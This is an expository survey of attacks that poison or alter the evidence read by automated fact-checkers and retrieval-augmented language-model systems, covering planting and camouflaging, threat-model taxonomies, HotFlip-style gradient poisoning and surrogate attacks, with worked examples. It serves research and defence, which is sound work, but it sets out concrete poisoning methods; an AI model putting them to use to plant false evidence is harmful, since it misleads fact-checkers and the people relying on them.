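# How much an attacker must know to mislead an automated fact-checker through its evidence

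## What does an automated fact-checker do with evidence, and where can it be altered?

An automated fact-checker is a computer program that takes a factual claim, retrieves documents about it, and returns a verdict on whether the documents support the claim. Researchers build such programs mainly because professional fact-checkers cannot keep up with the volume of false claims online. The documents come from Wikipedia, news sites or the wider web, and the operator of the program usually controls few of them. Someone who can add or alter documents may therefore change a verdict without altering the program. Researchers have made very different assumptions about how much that person must know about the program and the documents it already draws on. Most work on fact-checking, as *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) notes, assumes that the documents are trustworthy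 and scores systems only on how well they retrieve and classify.

### One claim through the pipeline

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides the work into claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification production. Claim detection means picking out statements worth checking. Attacks on evidence take effect after that step.

One test case in *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) is the claim "Fox 2000 Pictures released the film Soul Food". KGAT, the fact-checker attacked in the paper, retrieves evidence from Wikipedia, which is its corpus, or document collection. It first finds pages whose titles match the claim. A retriever, here a model built on the language model BERT, then scores the sentences on those pages for relevance to the claim and keeps the best five. The passages kept are called the evidence set, and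 their number is called *k*. For this claim, the set includes a sentence from the film's article that describes it as a 1997 comedy drama released by Fox 2000 Pictures.

The verifier, a second model, reads the claim and the five sentences and assigns a probability to each verdict: Supported, Refuted or Not Enough Information. It returns Supported, with a probability of 0.96.

These verdicts describe how a claim relates to a corpus, so a claim can be true without being Supported. The annotation rules for this kind of task include the example "Shakira is Canadian". A sentence calling her a Colombian singer does not refute the claim, because people can hold two citizenships. The right label is therefore Not Enough Information.

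The last step is to justify the verdict. The simplest systems just show the retrieved sentences. Newer ones write a short explanation with links to sources, which helps a human reader check the verdict but may also show an attacker which passages influenced it.

### Three designs and their corpora

KGAT belongs to a generation of trained classifiers developed around FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018, *FEVER*) built it from the introductory sections of Wikipedia articles as of June 2017. Annotators turned sentences from popular pages into short claims, then altered many of the claims by negating them, swapping one entity for another, or making them more or less specific. Other annotators labelled the results and marked the sentences that settled each one. The first system Thorne and colleagues tried retrieved five pages by word overlap, kept five sentences,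 and gave the right verdict 50.91% of the time, or 31.87% when the right evidence was also required. Much of the loss occurred during retrieval. For development claims that needed evidence, the five pages contained all of it in 55.30% of cases, and the five sentences in 44.22%. KGAT does far better. Before any attack, Abdelnabi and Fritz measured its accuracy at 89.0% on Supported claims, 71.2% on Refuted ones and 72.4% on the rest.

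FEVER's size makes it convenient for experiments, but its claims are artificial and its corpus is a single, fairly well-moderated website. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) was designed to fix this, using 4,568 real claims investigated by 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators broke each investigation into questions and answers, supported the answers with web pages, and used a search tool restricted to pages published before the claim. *AVeriTeC* also adds a fourth verdict, for conflicting evidence and for claims that are technically true but leave out important context.

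Searching the live web for thousands of claims is expensive, so the organisers of a 2024 competition on this dataset supplied a "knowledge store", a fixed collection of pages for each claim. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that they filled it with results from Google searches based on the claim and on the annotators' questions and answers, results from further searches designed to bring in plausible but irrelevant pages, and the annotators' own sources. The average claim has 955 documents. Of the 15 teams whose systems the organisers analysed, three searched Google and the rest used the store.

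A common approach is to have a general-purpose language model read passages from such a store. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) describes a system that uses plain retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches passages and adds them to the model's input. The retriever picks ten chunks of text from the roughly 1,000 documents stored for the claim, and the language model GPT-4o judges the claim against them. Unlike KGAT's verifier, GPT-4o needs no training on labelled claims, and it already holds a good deal of information from its earlier training.

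An agent goes further and decides what to look for. Given the Soul Food claim, it might ask who produced the film, which company distributed it, and whether another film has the same name, then search for each answer separately. InFact, which won the 2024 competition, writes out such sub-questions. A related system, DEFAME (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024), plans its searches as it goes. It summarises what it finds, reasons about the claim, and picks a verdict. If the evidence is insufficient, it repeats the process, for up to three rounds in total. It then writes a justification.

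When a fact-checker splits a claim into questions, an attacker has to anticipate those questions too. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a story that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A passage that only repeats the story matches a search for the claim, but it matches much less well when the fact-checker asks what kind of source first published the letter. That question leads to a satirical website.

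In ordinary use, DEFAME sends its queries to Google and reads the top three pages for each. When Braun et al. tested it on AVeriTeC, they switched it to the fixed store, with five results per search. He et al. kept this setup when they attacked DEFAME and InFact. The planted passages competed with about 823 clean ones per claim, so they did not face the open web or Google's ranking.

How much the evidence affects the verdict depends on what the model already knows. On AVeriTeC's development claims, *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists GPT-4o at 53.2% accuracy with no evidence and InFact, which uses GPT-4o with the knowledge store, at 72.4%. Braun and colleagues found a smaller gap, with GPT-4o alone at 62.1% and DEFAME at 70.5%. But on 300 claims that fact-checkers reviewed after GPT-4o's training data ended, GPT-4o alone scored only 35.2%, while DEFAME scored 69.7%. Altered evidence can probably do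 the most damage on recent claims, because the model has learned little that could contradict it.

### Planting and camouflaging

An attacker can rarely edit the evidence set directly. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) lists the earlier points where an attacker can interfere: when someone creates a document, when it enters the corpus, and when the retriever searches for and ranks documents.

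Abdelnabi and Fritz sort attacks by their goal. *Planting* means adding or rewriting evidence so that it supports the verdict the attacker wants. To change the verdict on the Soul Food claim to Refuted, they wrote a counterclaim, that Columbia Pictures released the film, and had a language model generate sentences supporting it. Three of these sentences reached the top five, but the verdict stayed at Supported and its probability fell only from 0.96 to 0.86.

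Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that this apparent robustness comes from the verifier relying on any sentence that agrees with the claim and giving little weight to those that disagree. If so, the tendency that protected a true claim here would also make false claims easy to support, and planted support for false claims did succeed far more often in their tests.

*Camouflaging* means changing relevant evidence so that the system no longer retrieves it or the evidence no longer settles the claim. One method is to paraphrase a sentence, which can remove the decisive detail. This failed for Soul Food because the paraphrase dropped two of the producers but kept the distributor. It worked for the false claim that the music producer Murda Beatz's real name is Marshall Mathers. The original sentence includes his birth name, Shane Lee Lindstrom, but the paraphrase only describes him as a hip hop producer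 from Fort Erie, Ontario, which is true but doesn't settle the claim.

Both kinds of attack need write access, the ability to put text into the corpus. The weaker form lets an attacker *add* documents but not change existing ones. In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (2022), for instance, Du, Bosselut and Manning generated ten false articles per claim and placed them alongside the genuine ones. The stronger form lets an attacker *replace* existing documents, as in the Murda Beatz case. Planting can use either form, but the camouflaging attacks in *Fact-Saboteurs* depended on replacement. Some tests include both, such as *GPE* (2026), a benchmark for fact-checkers under attack that raises the proportion of false documents step by step, by replacing documents or adding them.

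An attacker's write access doesn't determine what the attacker knows about the system. The literature describes this knowledge with terms from computer security. With *white-box access*, the attacker knows a model's architecture and parameters and can compute its scores directly. Abdelnabi and Fritz assume white-box access to the retriever in their main experiments, so their attacker can rank sentences exactly as the defender will. With *black-box access*, the attacker doesn't know the model's internals but may still be able to query it. In the work of He and colleagues, for example, the attacker cannot see inside DEFAME but can submit a claim and read the verdict and justification.

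An attacker without the real model can prepare the attack on a stand-in, called a *surrogate*. Abdelnabi and Fritz used simpler models that read one sentence at a time as surrogates for KGAT's verifier, which weighs five sentences together. An attack *transfers* if it works against a system other than the one it was built against. When Abdelnabi and Fritz ran their finished attacks on verifiers based on RoBERTa, a different language model, the attacks that changed the meaning of the evidence transferred well, but those that altered individual characters were somewhat less effective.

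A larger line of research leaves the evidence intact and rewords the claim instead. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, count 38 attacks on claims and 13 on evidence. Rewording can also disrupt retrieval. In one case they cite, putting FEVER claims into conversational language cut a retriever's recall from 90% to 72.2%. Attacks on claims require no write access to the evidence. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) targets claims for this reason, arguing that evidence is hard to control when a system searches the open web.

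### Measuring success

The oldest measure is accuracy after the attack. One planting method in *Fact-Saboteurs* cut KGAT's accuracy on Refuted claims from 71.2% to 38.4%. The starting figure matters because KGAT got more than a quarter of these claims wrong even without the attack.

The *attack success rate* is the share of targeted claims for which the system returns the verdict the attacker wanted. He and colleagues compute it only over claims that the system judged correctly before the attack, which excludes its existing errors. They count a success only if the verdict flips from Supported to Refuted or the reverse. A second figure, the system fail rate, counts every wrong verdict, including a change to Not Enough Evidence. The distinction is useful for planting, but camouflaging is usually meant to produce Not Enough Evidence, so counting only flips would miss most of its effect.

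Retrieval needs to be measured separately, and published papers do this in two ways that are easy to confuse. Abdelnabi and Fritz report the share of planted or altered sentences that the system retrieved, while He et al. report the share of retrieved passages that were planted.

These numbers can differ widely. Suppose a fact-checker judges ten claims correctly, reading five passages for each. An attacker then plants two passages per claim, and the retriever returns 16 of those 20. Three verdicts change to the one the attacker wanted, two change to Not Enough Information, and five stay the same.

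| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted passages retrieved | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Planted share of retrieved passages | 16 of 50 | 32% |
| Attack success rate | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| System fail rate | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Accuracy after the attack | 5 of 10 | 50% |

These findings are consistent, because a verifier can receive a planted passage without changing its verdict, either because the passage misses the point in dispute or because a clean one outweighs it. Soul Food is an extreme case, in which planted sentences took three of the five places and the verdict did not change.

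The same gap appears in real results. He and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack designed for general retrieval-augmented systems, on DEFAME, planting passages equal to 8% of the clean ones. Planted text made up 83.9% of what DEFAME retrieved, but the attack success rate was only 42.4%. When they used their own attack on InFact at a planting rate of 1%, planted text made up only 25.4% of the retrieved evidence, but the attack still flipped 46.0% of the verdicts.

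## How do threat models state what an attacker knows?

A threat model is the part of a security paper that describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and constraints. The goal here is usually a particular wrong verdict on a chosen claim. Knowledge is what the attacker has learned about the system. Capability is what the attacker can change; in attacks on evidence, the attacker can write to the corpus. Constraints are further limits, such as a maximum number of planted passages or a need to avoid suspicion.

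An attacker's knowledge of a fact-checker is separate from their ability to change its evidence. A volunteer Wikipedia editor can change articles without knowing which fact-checkers use them as evidence, while someone who has downloaded a fact-checker's exact retriever may be unable to add a word to the news archive it searches.

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen et al., 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents that search the web and write reports, ranks attackers by what they can do and treats what they know separately. The weakest active attacker publishes web pages. A stronger one edits pages that other people own and that agents already retrieve often, such as forum threads or encyclopedia entries, and an even stronger one inserts entries directly into search results. Luo and colleagues argue that papers should report the attacker's knowledge together with the capability level,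 because success rates are otherwise not comparable. For example, a 50% success rate for an attacker who only published a web page is not equivalent to the same rate for one who also knew the retriever's parameters.

### Perfect and limited knowledge

The usual levels of knowledge come from earlier research on spam filters and malware detectors. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, studied how someone could alter a malicious PDF file so that a classifier would accept it. They listed five things the attacker might know:

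- some or all of the training data
- how the classifier represents a file as a set of numerical features
- the type of learning algorithm
- the trained classifier itself
- the classifier's answers to files that the attacker submits

They then tested two attackers. With *perfect knowledge*, the attacker has the trained classifier and can compute its score g(x) for any file x, where a high score means "malicious". The attacker changes the file step by step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. With *limited knowledge*, the attacker still knows the features and the type of classifier, but has neither the trained classifier nor its training data. This attacker collects a surrogate dataset from the same underlying distribution as the defender's data, for instance by gathering spam and legitimate email from another source. A classifier trained on that dataset gives an estimated score,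 ĝ(x), and the attacker solves

minimise ĝ(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

where x₀ is the original file and d_max is the largest change allowed. The minimisation is the goal, and the difference between g and ĝ is the missing knowledge. The limit d_max reflects how far the attacker can alter the file. If the real classifier answers queries, the attacker can also relabel the surrogate dataset with its answers, which should bring ĝ closer to g.

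An attacker with limited knowledge in this sense still knows the features and the type of model, and has data of the same kind as the training data. The attacker lacks only the actual training examples and the parameters learned from them.

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a later study of Android malware detection, writes the attacker's knowledge as θ = (D, X, f), where D is the training data, X the features and f the classifier. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the features but has only surrogates for the training data and classifier, written (D̂, X, f̂). The study treats perfect knowledge as unlikely in practice but worth testing, because it gives an upper bound on the damage. Researchers who attack retrieval systems often defend white-box tests on similar grounds.

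Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, found these levels too coarse. They pointed to two earlier papers with "black-box" attackers, one of whom knew all the features while the other had only the raw data. Real systems can also be partly secret. A commercial malware detector might have a published architecture but private training data, with only some of its features public.

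Suciu and colleagues proposed an alternative, the FAIL model, which describes three kinds of knowledge and one kind of control. The attacker may know some of the system's features, its learning algorithm, and some of its training instances, and may have leverage, meaning the ability to change certain features. An attacker's surrogate model can therefore differ from the real system in several ways at once. Most earlier tests of whether attacks transfer from a surrogate to the real system had varied only the algorithm. Suciu and colleagues considered varying only the algorithm a poor match for the security industry, where firms more often keep their features secret than their algorithms.

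They also used FAIL to audit published attacks. For each dimension, they checked whether the paper stated a limit on the attacker and whether the experiments tested that limit. If a paper omitted a relevant dimension, they recorded an implicit assumption.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, did something similar for 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. They sorted the attacks by four questions:

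- Can the attacker query the target before the final attempt?
- Does the target return only a label, scores for the few likeliest labels, or scores for all of them?
- How closely does the attacker's own data match the target's training data?
- Does the attacker have enough data to train a useful model?

The answer to the third question can be no overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap. Complete overlap includes both the target's actual training data and a fresh sample from the same distribution. Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for an attacker with plenty of data but only partial overlap or none. They thought this was the most realistic case, since anyone can collect large amounts of roughly similar images. They also showed that some new attacks had looked better than older ones only because the new attacker had more access. When they gave an older attack the same access,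 it sometimes outperformed the newer one.

Downloaded surrogates complicate the question of what data an attacker has. An attacker can download a model trained on data similar to the target's and benefit from that data without holding any of it. Suya and colleagues therefore classify such an attacker by the data used to train the downloaded model. The same issue arises in fact-checking, where the surrogate is now often a general-purpose language model.

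Querying is hard to place in these schemes because it is an action that gives the attacker knowledge. Biggio and colleagues list the classifier's answers under knowledge, Suciu and colleagues treat a query limit as a budget constraint, and Luo and colleagues count submitting queries as a capability. A threat model is clearer if it lists what the system reveals as a separate item. For a fact-checker, a verdict alone corresponds to the label-only case. A written justification fits none of the three kinds of feedback, which consist only of labels and scores.

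### The scheme of Abdelnabi and Fritz

The schemes for malware and images describe a single classifier. But a fact-checker has a retriever and a verifier, and an attacker may know one much better than the other. Abdelnabi and Fritz therefore give each component its own symbol. The defender, D, has a retriever R_D, a verifier V_D and a dataset of labelled claims S_D. The attacker, A, has counterparts R_A, V_A and S_A.

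Each assumption about what the attacker knows is then a relation between the two sets. R_A = R_D means the attacker has white-box access to the retriever. V_A ≠ V_D means the attacker uses a surrogate verifier. S_A ⊆ S_D means every labelled claim the attacker holds is also in the defender's dataset.

Knowledge is one of four dimensions in their taxonomy:

- *Targets*: whether the attacker wants to camouflage evidence or plant it.
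- *Constraints*: how much of the original context the altered evidence must keep, and whether the attacker can replace text in the corpus or only add to it.
- *Capabilities*: which models the attacker needs in order to compute the attack.
- *Knowledge*: how much access the attacker has to R_D, V_D and S_D.

An edit keeps more of a sentence's "context" when it replaces less of the sentence's information with new and possibly false information. A paraphrase that leaves out a detail keeps the context because it adds nothing new, while a newly generated sentence keeps much less of it. This difference could matter on a closely moderated page, where an editor may notice an unfamiliar assertion sooner than a missing detail.

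The models an attacker needs depend on the method. An attacker who edits existing evidence needs a retriever, R_A, to find the sentences the defender will probably retrieve. The attacker needs V_A to check whether a sentence will affect the verdict. An attacker who writes new sentences may not need a retriever but does need a text generator.

Some combinations of the four dimensions don't make sense. Camouflaging applies only to claims with a verdict of Supported or Refuted, because a claim marked Not Enough Information has no relevant evidence to hide.

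This taxonomy uses "capabilities" differently from older ones, which can mislead readers who compare them. Biggio and colleagues use the word for what the attacker can alter. Abdelnabi and Fritz put that under "constraints" and use "capabilities" for the attacker's own tools.

Their experiments vary the attacker's knowledge of the three components to different degrees. For the retriever, they test an attacker who has the real one (R_A = R_D), one whose surrogate has the same architecture, and one whose surrogate has a different architecture. They never give the attacker the real verifier or assume the attacker knows its design, and V_A is always a single-sentence surrogate.

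For the data, they test an attacker who holds only part of S_D. They consider this reasonable for Wikipedia, where the main obstacle would be the work of writing and labelling claims, so the attacker would have fewer of them. Strictly, though, this is a stronger assumption than the surrogate data of Biggio and colleagues, because an attacker with a subset of S_D has some of the defender's actual examples, while one who wrote new claims from Wikipedia would only have similar ones. Both attackers count as having complete overlap on the scale of Suya and colleagues.

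The notation also leaves some things out. If *c* is the claim, *C* the corpus and *P* the set of planted passages, the verdict after a planting attack is

V_D(*c*, R_D(*c*, *C* ∪ *P*))

The retriever selects an evidence set from the enlarged corpus, and the verifier judges the claim against it. To predict the result exactly, an attacker would need the verifier V_D, the retriever R_D, the claim *c* and the corpus *C*. Abdelnabi and Fritz have symbols for the verifier and the retriever, and S_A helps the attacker train substitutes for them. They have no symbols for knowledge of the corpus, the claim's wording, or verdicts the attacker has already seen. This hardly matters in their experiments, because the corpus is Wikipedia, which anyone can read, and the attacker starts from a known claim. Later papers differ mainly in what they assume about these three kinds of knowledge.

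### Attackers described as black-box

Many of these later papers concern retrieval-augmented systems that answer questions instead of checking claims. Here the user's question takes the place of the claim, and the language model that answers it takes the place of the verifier. Most of the papers call their attacker black-box, but they describe quite different attackers.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who knows the exact question but cannot read the corpus and can neither inspect nor query the language model. Its black-box and white-box settings differ only in the attacker's access to the retriever. In the black-box setting, the attacker cannot inspect or query the retriever, while in the white-box setting, the attacker has its parameters. Zou and colleagues include the white-box setting partly because some systems use publicly available retrievers. They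 also appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its method secret.

*InceptionRAG* (2026) assumes a "strict black-box" attacker, who has no access to parameters, gradients, embedding weights or token probabilities. The attacker can still query the language model through its public interface, so the "strict" setting gives the attacker more access than the ordinary black-box setting of Zou and colleagues. By querying the language model alone, the attacker can learn how it responds to a given passage, but not which passages the full system would retrieve.

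*TriShieldRAG* (2026) defines a black-box attacker by both knowledge and capability. The attacker knows only the target question and has write access to the corpus. Someone who knew equally little but could not add documents would not meet the definition.

He and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who cannot access the fact-checker's training data or internals but can read its verdict and justification for every target claim before the attack. The justification indicates which parts of the claim most influenced the verdict, and the attacker plants more passages about those parts.

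*ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Zou and colleagues and He and colleagues as precedents for its black-box setting. Its attacker knows the claim but receives no feedback from the target system. The attacker searches the open web for the kind of evidence the system is likely to retrieve, and tests draft passages on a surrogate verifier, GPT-4o. Because GPT-4o is also one of the 11 verifiers in the experiments, Wu and colleagues count only the other ten as tests of black-box transfer. In the notation of Abdelnabi and Fritz, the attacker in the GPT-4o test happens to use the same underlying model as the defender, even though the threat model rules out knowing this.

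All these attackers know the claim or question. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption too. Its attacker doesn't know the retriever, the language model, the corpus, the system's instructions or what users will ask. The attacker starts with one genuine document, generates questions people might ask about it, and uses surrogate models to prepare a single false document. The paper evaluates the attack on the datasets' real questions, which the attacker has not seen.

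They also list six requirements that earlier attacks impose:

- white-box access to gradients
- access to the retriever's outputs
- the power to alter users' queries
- knowledge of the exact query
- knowledge of the general topic of queries
- knowledge of other documents in the corpus

By this count, the black-box version of PoisonedRAG requires the attacker to know only one thing, the exact query, and MIRAGE requires nothing, although its attacker still chooses which fact to falsify. The closest equivalent in fact-checking would be an attacker who knows that a story is disputed but cannot predict how the claim will be worded.

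*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) makes a similar assumption about agents that search the live web. The attacker doesn't know the user's question, the agent's search queries or the models it uses, but can use the same search engine. The attacker searches for a topic in many ways, finds public pages that keep appearing, such as Reddit threads, and adds text to one of them.

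The experiments give the attacker somewhat more information than that. An agent breaks a question into its own searches, which may return different pages from a search for the original question. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose their target pages from the searches the agents made, although the attacker in the threat model cannot see those searches.

In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) are unusually careful to describe their setting as "black-box with respect to the victim RAG components ...". Their attacker knows the target question, chooses the wrong answer, and uses a surrogate language model to check whether a draft document produces that answer. They also list what the attack doesn't use, namely the target model's parameters, architecture, instructions and outputs, and the identity of the retriever. A reader can check this list against the procedure more easily than a statement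 about what an imagined attacker knows.

"Gray-box" is no more precise, because it can cover both a limit on what the attacker can change and a limit on what the attacker can see, which need not occur together. *Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives its attacker full white-box access to the retriever and the language model, but only "gray-box" access to the corpus. The attacker can add a few documents, usually one per question, but cannot edit or delete existing ones. The attacker can also see which documents the system retrieves for the question, which Wang and colleagues justify by noting that many systems cite their sources.

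### Comparing the assumptions

A paper's threat model may also fail to match its attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* describes an attacker who knows the architectures of the retriever and the verifier, can generate text with a language model, and can add sentences to the corpus. The attack does not directly use either architecture. The language model receives a claim and its correct verdict, then writes five sentences that favour a wrong verdict.

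The attacker needs the defender's training claims and their verdicts, a requirement that the formal description omits. The researchers wrote false sentences for all 1,612 training claims in one dataset and all 10,065 in another. They added these only to the collection from which the verifier's training evidence came, and retrieved evidence for the test claims from a clean corpus. The false sentences could therefore affect a test verdict only through what the verifier had learned. The other attacks discussed here supply false or altered evidence when the system answers. By the standard of Suciu and colleagues, access to the training claims is an implicit assumption, and a demanding one if the defender's dataset is private.

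One remedy is to record each kind of knowledge separately. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) does this for the corpus, the retriever, the language model and the target query. The table below also includes labelled data, the outputs an attacker sees, and write access. "Unknown" means the threat model excludes that knowledge, and "not stated" means the threat model doesn't address it. For question-answering systems, "verifier" means the language model that writes the answer, and "claim" means the user's question.

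| Attack | Retriever | Verifier | Labelled data | Corpus | Claim | System outputs | Write access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelnabi and Fritz | White-box, or a surrogate | Surrogate | All or part of the defender's | Readable | Known | Not used | Replace or add |
| Zou and colleagues | Unknown, or white-box | Unknown | Not used | Unknown | Exact wording | None | Add |
| Wang and colleagues | White-box | White-box | Not used | Sees retrieved documents | Known | Retrieved documents | Add, usually one document |
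| He and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown | Training data unknown | Not stated | Known | Verdict and justification | Add |
| Wu and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown; surrogate | Not used | Unknown; web search instead | Known | None | Add, up to five passages |
| Chen and colleagues | Unknown; surrogate | Unknown; surrogate | Not used | Unknown; one source document | Fact known, wording unknown | None | Add one document |
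| Lu and colleagues | Not used | Not used; surrogate | Not used | Not stated | Exact wording | Not used | Add one document |
| *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* | Architecture known | Architecture known | Training claims and verdicts | Not stated | Training claims only | Not stated | Add to training evidence |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown | Not used | Same search engine | Topic only | None in the threat model; agents' searches in the tests | Add to or edit public pages |

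Labelled data matters in only two of these attacks, both on fact-checkers whose verifiers are trained classifiers. Attackers who use a general-purpose language model as a surrogate don't need to train it on labelled claims, but they rely on what it has already learned, which may overlap heavily with what the target model learned. None of the threat models measures this overlap.

In the table, only Wang and colleagues give the attacker white-box access to the verifier, and they attack general retrieval-augmented systems. Liu and colleagues, who surveyed attacks on fact-checkers, found that most attacks on claims assume a black-box verifier, and called for more work on white-box attacks. They also describe black-box access for attackers who target evidence, and distinguish these attackers by the material they work from: the existing evidence, the claim, an outside collection of documents, the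 passages retrieved for the claim, or the system's justification.

Liu and colleagues chose not to organise their survey by model access because papers report it less consistently than the component an attack targets or the amount of text it changes. In malware detection, perfect-knowledge attacks gave researchers an upper bound against which to judge weaker attackers. There are few white-box tests of the verifiers in fact-checking systems, so there is little evidence of where that bound lies for them.

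## How much does it help to know the retriever?

Many retrievers are public, so white-box access is more plausible for a retriever than for most verifiers. Zou and colleagues give the example of ChatRTX, a retrieval-augmented system from NVIDIA whose default retriever anyone can download. An attacker who guesses the right model then has all its parameters. How much the parameters help depends on the kind of text the attacker plants and whether they already know the claim.

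### How a retriever ranks passages

Most recent retrievers are *dense*, which means that they convert the claim and each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, and compare the two. For a claim *c* and a passage *d*, the score is

S(*c*, *d*) = Sim(f_Q(*c*), f_T(*d*))

where f_Q encodes the claim, f_T encodes the passage (they may be the same model), and Sim is usually the dot product or the cosine. The dot product multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. The cosine divides this total by the lengths of both vectors, so that only their directions count.

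Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the claim "Fox 2000 Pictures released the film Soul Food" has the vector (0.8, 0.6), and the fact-checker keeps the top two passages. The vectors below are invented, and all have length 1, so the dot product and the cosine are equal.

| Passage | Vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article on the film | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.768 + 0.168 | 0.94 |
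| Article on Fox 2000 Pictures | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.224 + 0.576 | 0.80 |
| Article on soul food as a cuisine | (0.80, −0.60) | 0.640 − 0.360 | 0.28 |
| Planted passage | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.480 + 0.480 | 0.96 |

Before the attack, the evidence set contains the articles on the film and the studio. The planted passage names Columbia Pictures as the distributor but otherwise shares the claim's words, so its vector lies close to the claim's. It ranks first and displaces the article on the studio, leaving the verifier with one true passage and one false one. If the attacker had put the same false statement in a passage mainly about Columbia's other films, its vector might have been (0, 1), and it would have scored 0.60 and never reached the verifier. To get the passage retrieved, the attacker needed to know roughly how the claim was worded, but nothing about f_Q or f_T.

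### What gradients add

An attacker with white-box access can compute both a draft passage's score and the score's gradient, which shows how the score would change if the vector for one token (a word or part of a word) moved slightly. The gradient is useful because nobody can try every possible text. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) point out in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* that a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens allows about 10¹³⁵ different passages of 30 tokens.

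The standard shortcut is a method called HotFlip. To judge whether a token *v* would be a good replacement at some position in the passage, it computes

e_v · ∇S

where e_v is the vector for *v* and ∇S is the gradient of the score at that position. A higher value suggests a higher score after the swap. HotFlip then checks the most promising tokens with the retriever itself, keeps the best one, and repeats the process, often thousands of times. The estimate is rough. In a test by Su and colleagues, it put the best replacement first only 9% of the time, and in the top ten 58% of the time.

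The resulting text is often gibberish. One string that Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas generated for *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) includes the words "fair rhyme rhymes loyalists cougars marko". HotFlip maximises only similarity, so it keeps any token that increases it, even if the sentence stops making sense. Su and colleagues acknowledge that such passages are easy to detect and filter out.

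Such a string also contains nothing that could change a verdict. Zou and colleagues used strings of this kind as a baseline in their tests on question answering. They planted five strings per question, and the system retrieved five texts. On Natural Questions, a set of questions answered from Wikipedia, the system retrieved 99% of the planted strings (an F1 score of 0.99) but gave the attacker's chosen answer only 1% of the time.

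The gradient helps more against some retrievers than others. Su and colleagues compared HotFlip with their improved version of it and with a baseline that picked replacements at random. They added one optimised string to a collection of 10,000 passages and counted how often it reached the top 20 for questions they had not used to build it. Against Contriever, a widely used dense retriever, random replacement succeeded for 80.2% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 91.1% for HotFlip and 92.5% for the improved version. Against another retriever, ANCE, the figures were 31.0%, 65.7% and 80.9%. Against a version of the retriever DPR trained on the same set of questions, no method succeeded for much more than 2% of queries.

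Contriever is weak partly because it scores passages by dot product, which a string can raise just by having a longer vector. In the Soul Food example, stretching (0, 1) to (0, 3) would raise the dot product from 0.6 to 1.8, more than any other passage, while the cosine would stay at 0.6. In practice, Li and colleagues' optimised strings for Contriever had an average vector length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. For Dragon+, a more resistant retriever, the averages were 70.87 for optimised strings and 65.65 for normal passages. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also found the dot product easier to exploit than the cosine, particularly for white-box attackers.

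### Surrogate retrievers against a fact-checker

Abdelnabi and Fritz tested how much less effective an attack on KGAT is when the attacker prepares it with a retriever other than KGAT's own. The attacker used KGAT's BERT retriever, a second BERT model trained from a different random start, or ESIM, a weaker retriever with a different architecture.

The test covered three camouflaging attacks. The first swaps characters in the evidence for lookalikes or inserts invisible ones, so a person sees the same sentence but the model no longer recognises important words. The second replaces words, and the third paraphrases the sentence. The table shows KGAT's accuracy in per cent.

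| Attack | Claims | No attack | Same model | BERT, new random start | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible characters | Supported | 89.0 | 39.6 | 40.6 | 43.1 |
| Imperceptible characters | Refuted | 71.2 | 50.3 | 49.9 | 50.9 |
| Word replacement | Supported | 89.0 | 50.7 | 50.8 | 53.1 |
| Word replacement | Refuted | 71.2 | 60.1 | 59.8 | 60.9 |
| Paraphrase | Supported | 89.0 | 55.5 | 54.5 | No result |
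| Paraphrase | Refuted | 71.2 | 56.1 | 55.8 | No result |

The character attack lowered accuracy on supported claims by 49.4 percentage points with the real retriever and still lowered it by 45.9 points with ESIM.

Abdelnabi and Fritz call the second BERT model a black-box case, but it is a very mild one, because the attacker knows the architecture, has the same kind of training data, and lacks only the exact parameters from the defender's training run. A real attacker who knew this much about a retriever would probably have a copy of it. ESIM is a better test, although it too came from earlier work on FEVER.

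The differences are also small because the first two attacks use the retriever only to choose which sentences to edit, while a surrogate verifier guides the edits. So the result mostly means that different retrievers agree on which sentences in a Wikipedia article are relevant to a claim. Finding those sentences helps the attacker. When Abdelnabi and Fritz edited only the top-ranked sentence, the character attack still cut accuracy across supported and refuted claims to 53.7%, compared with 45.0% when they edited up to five.

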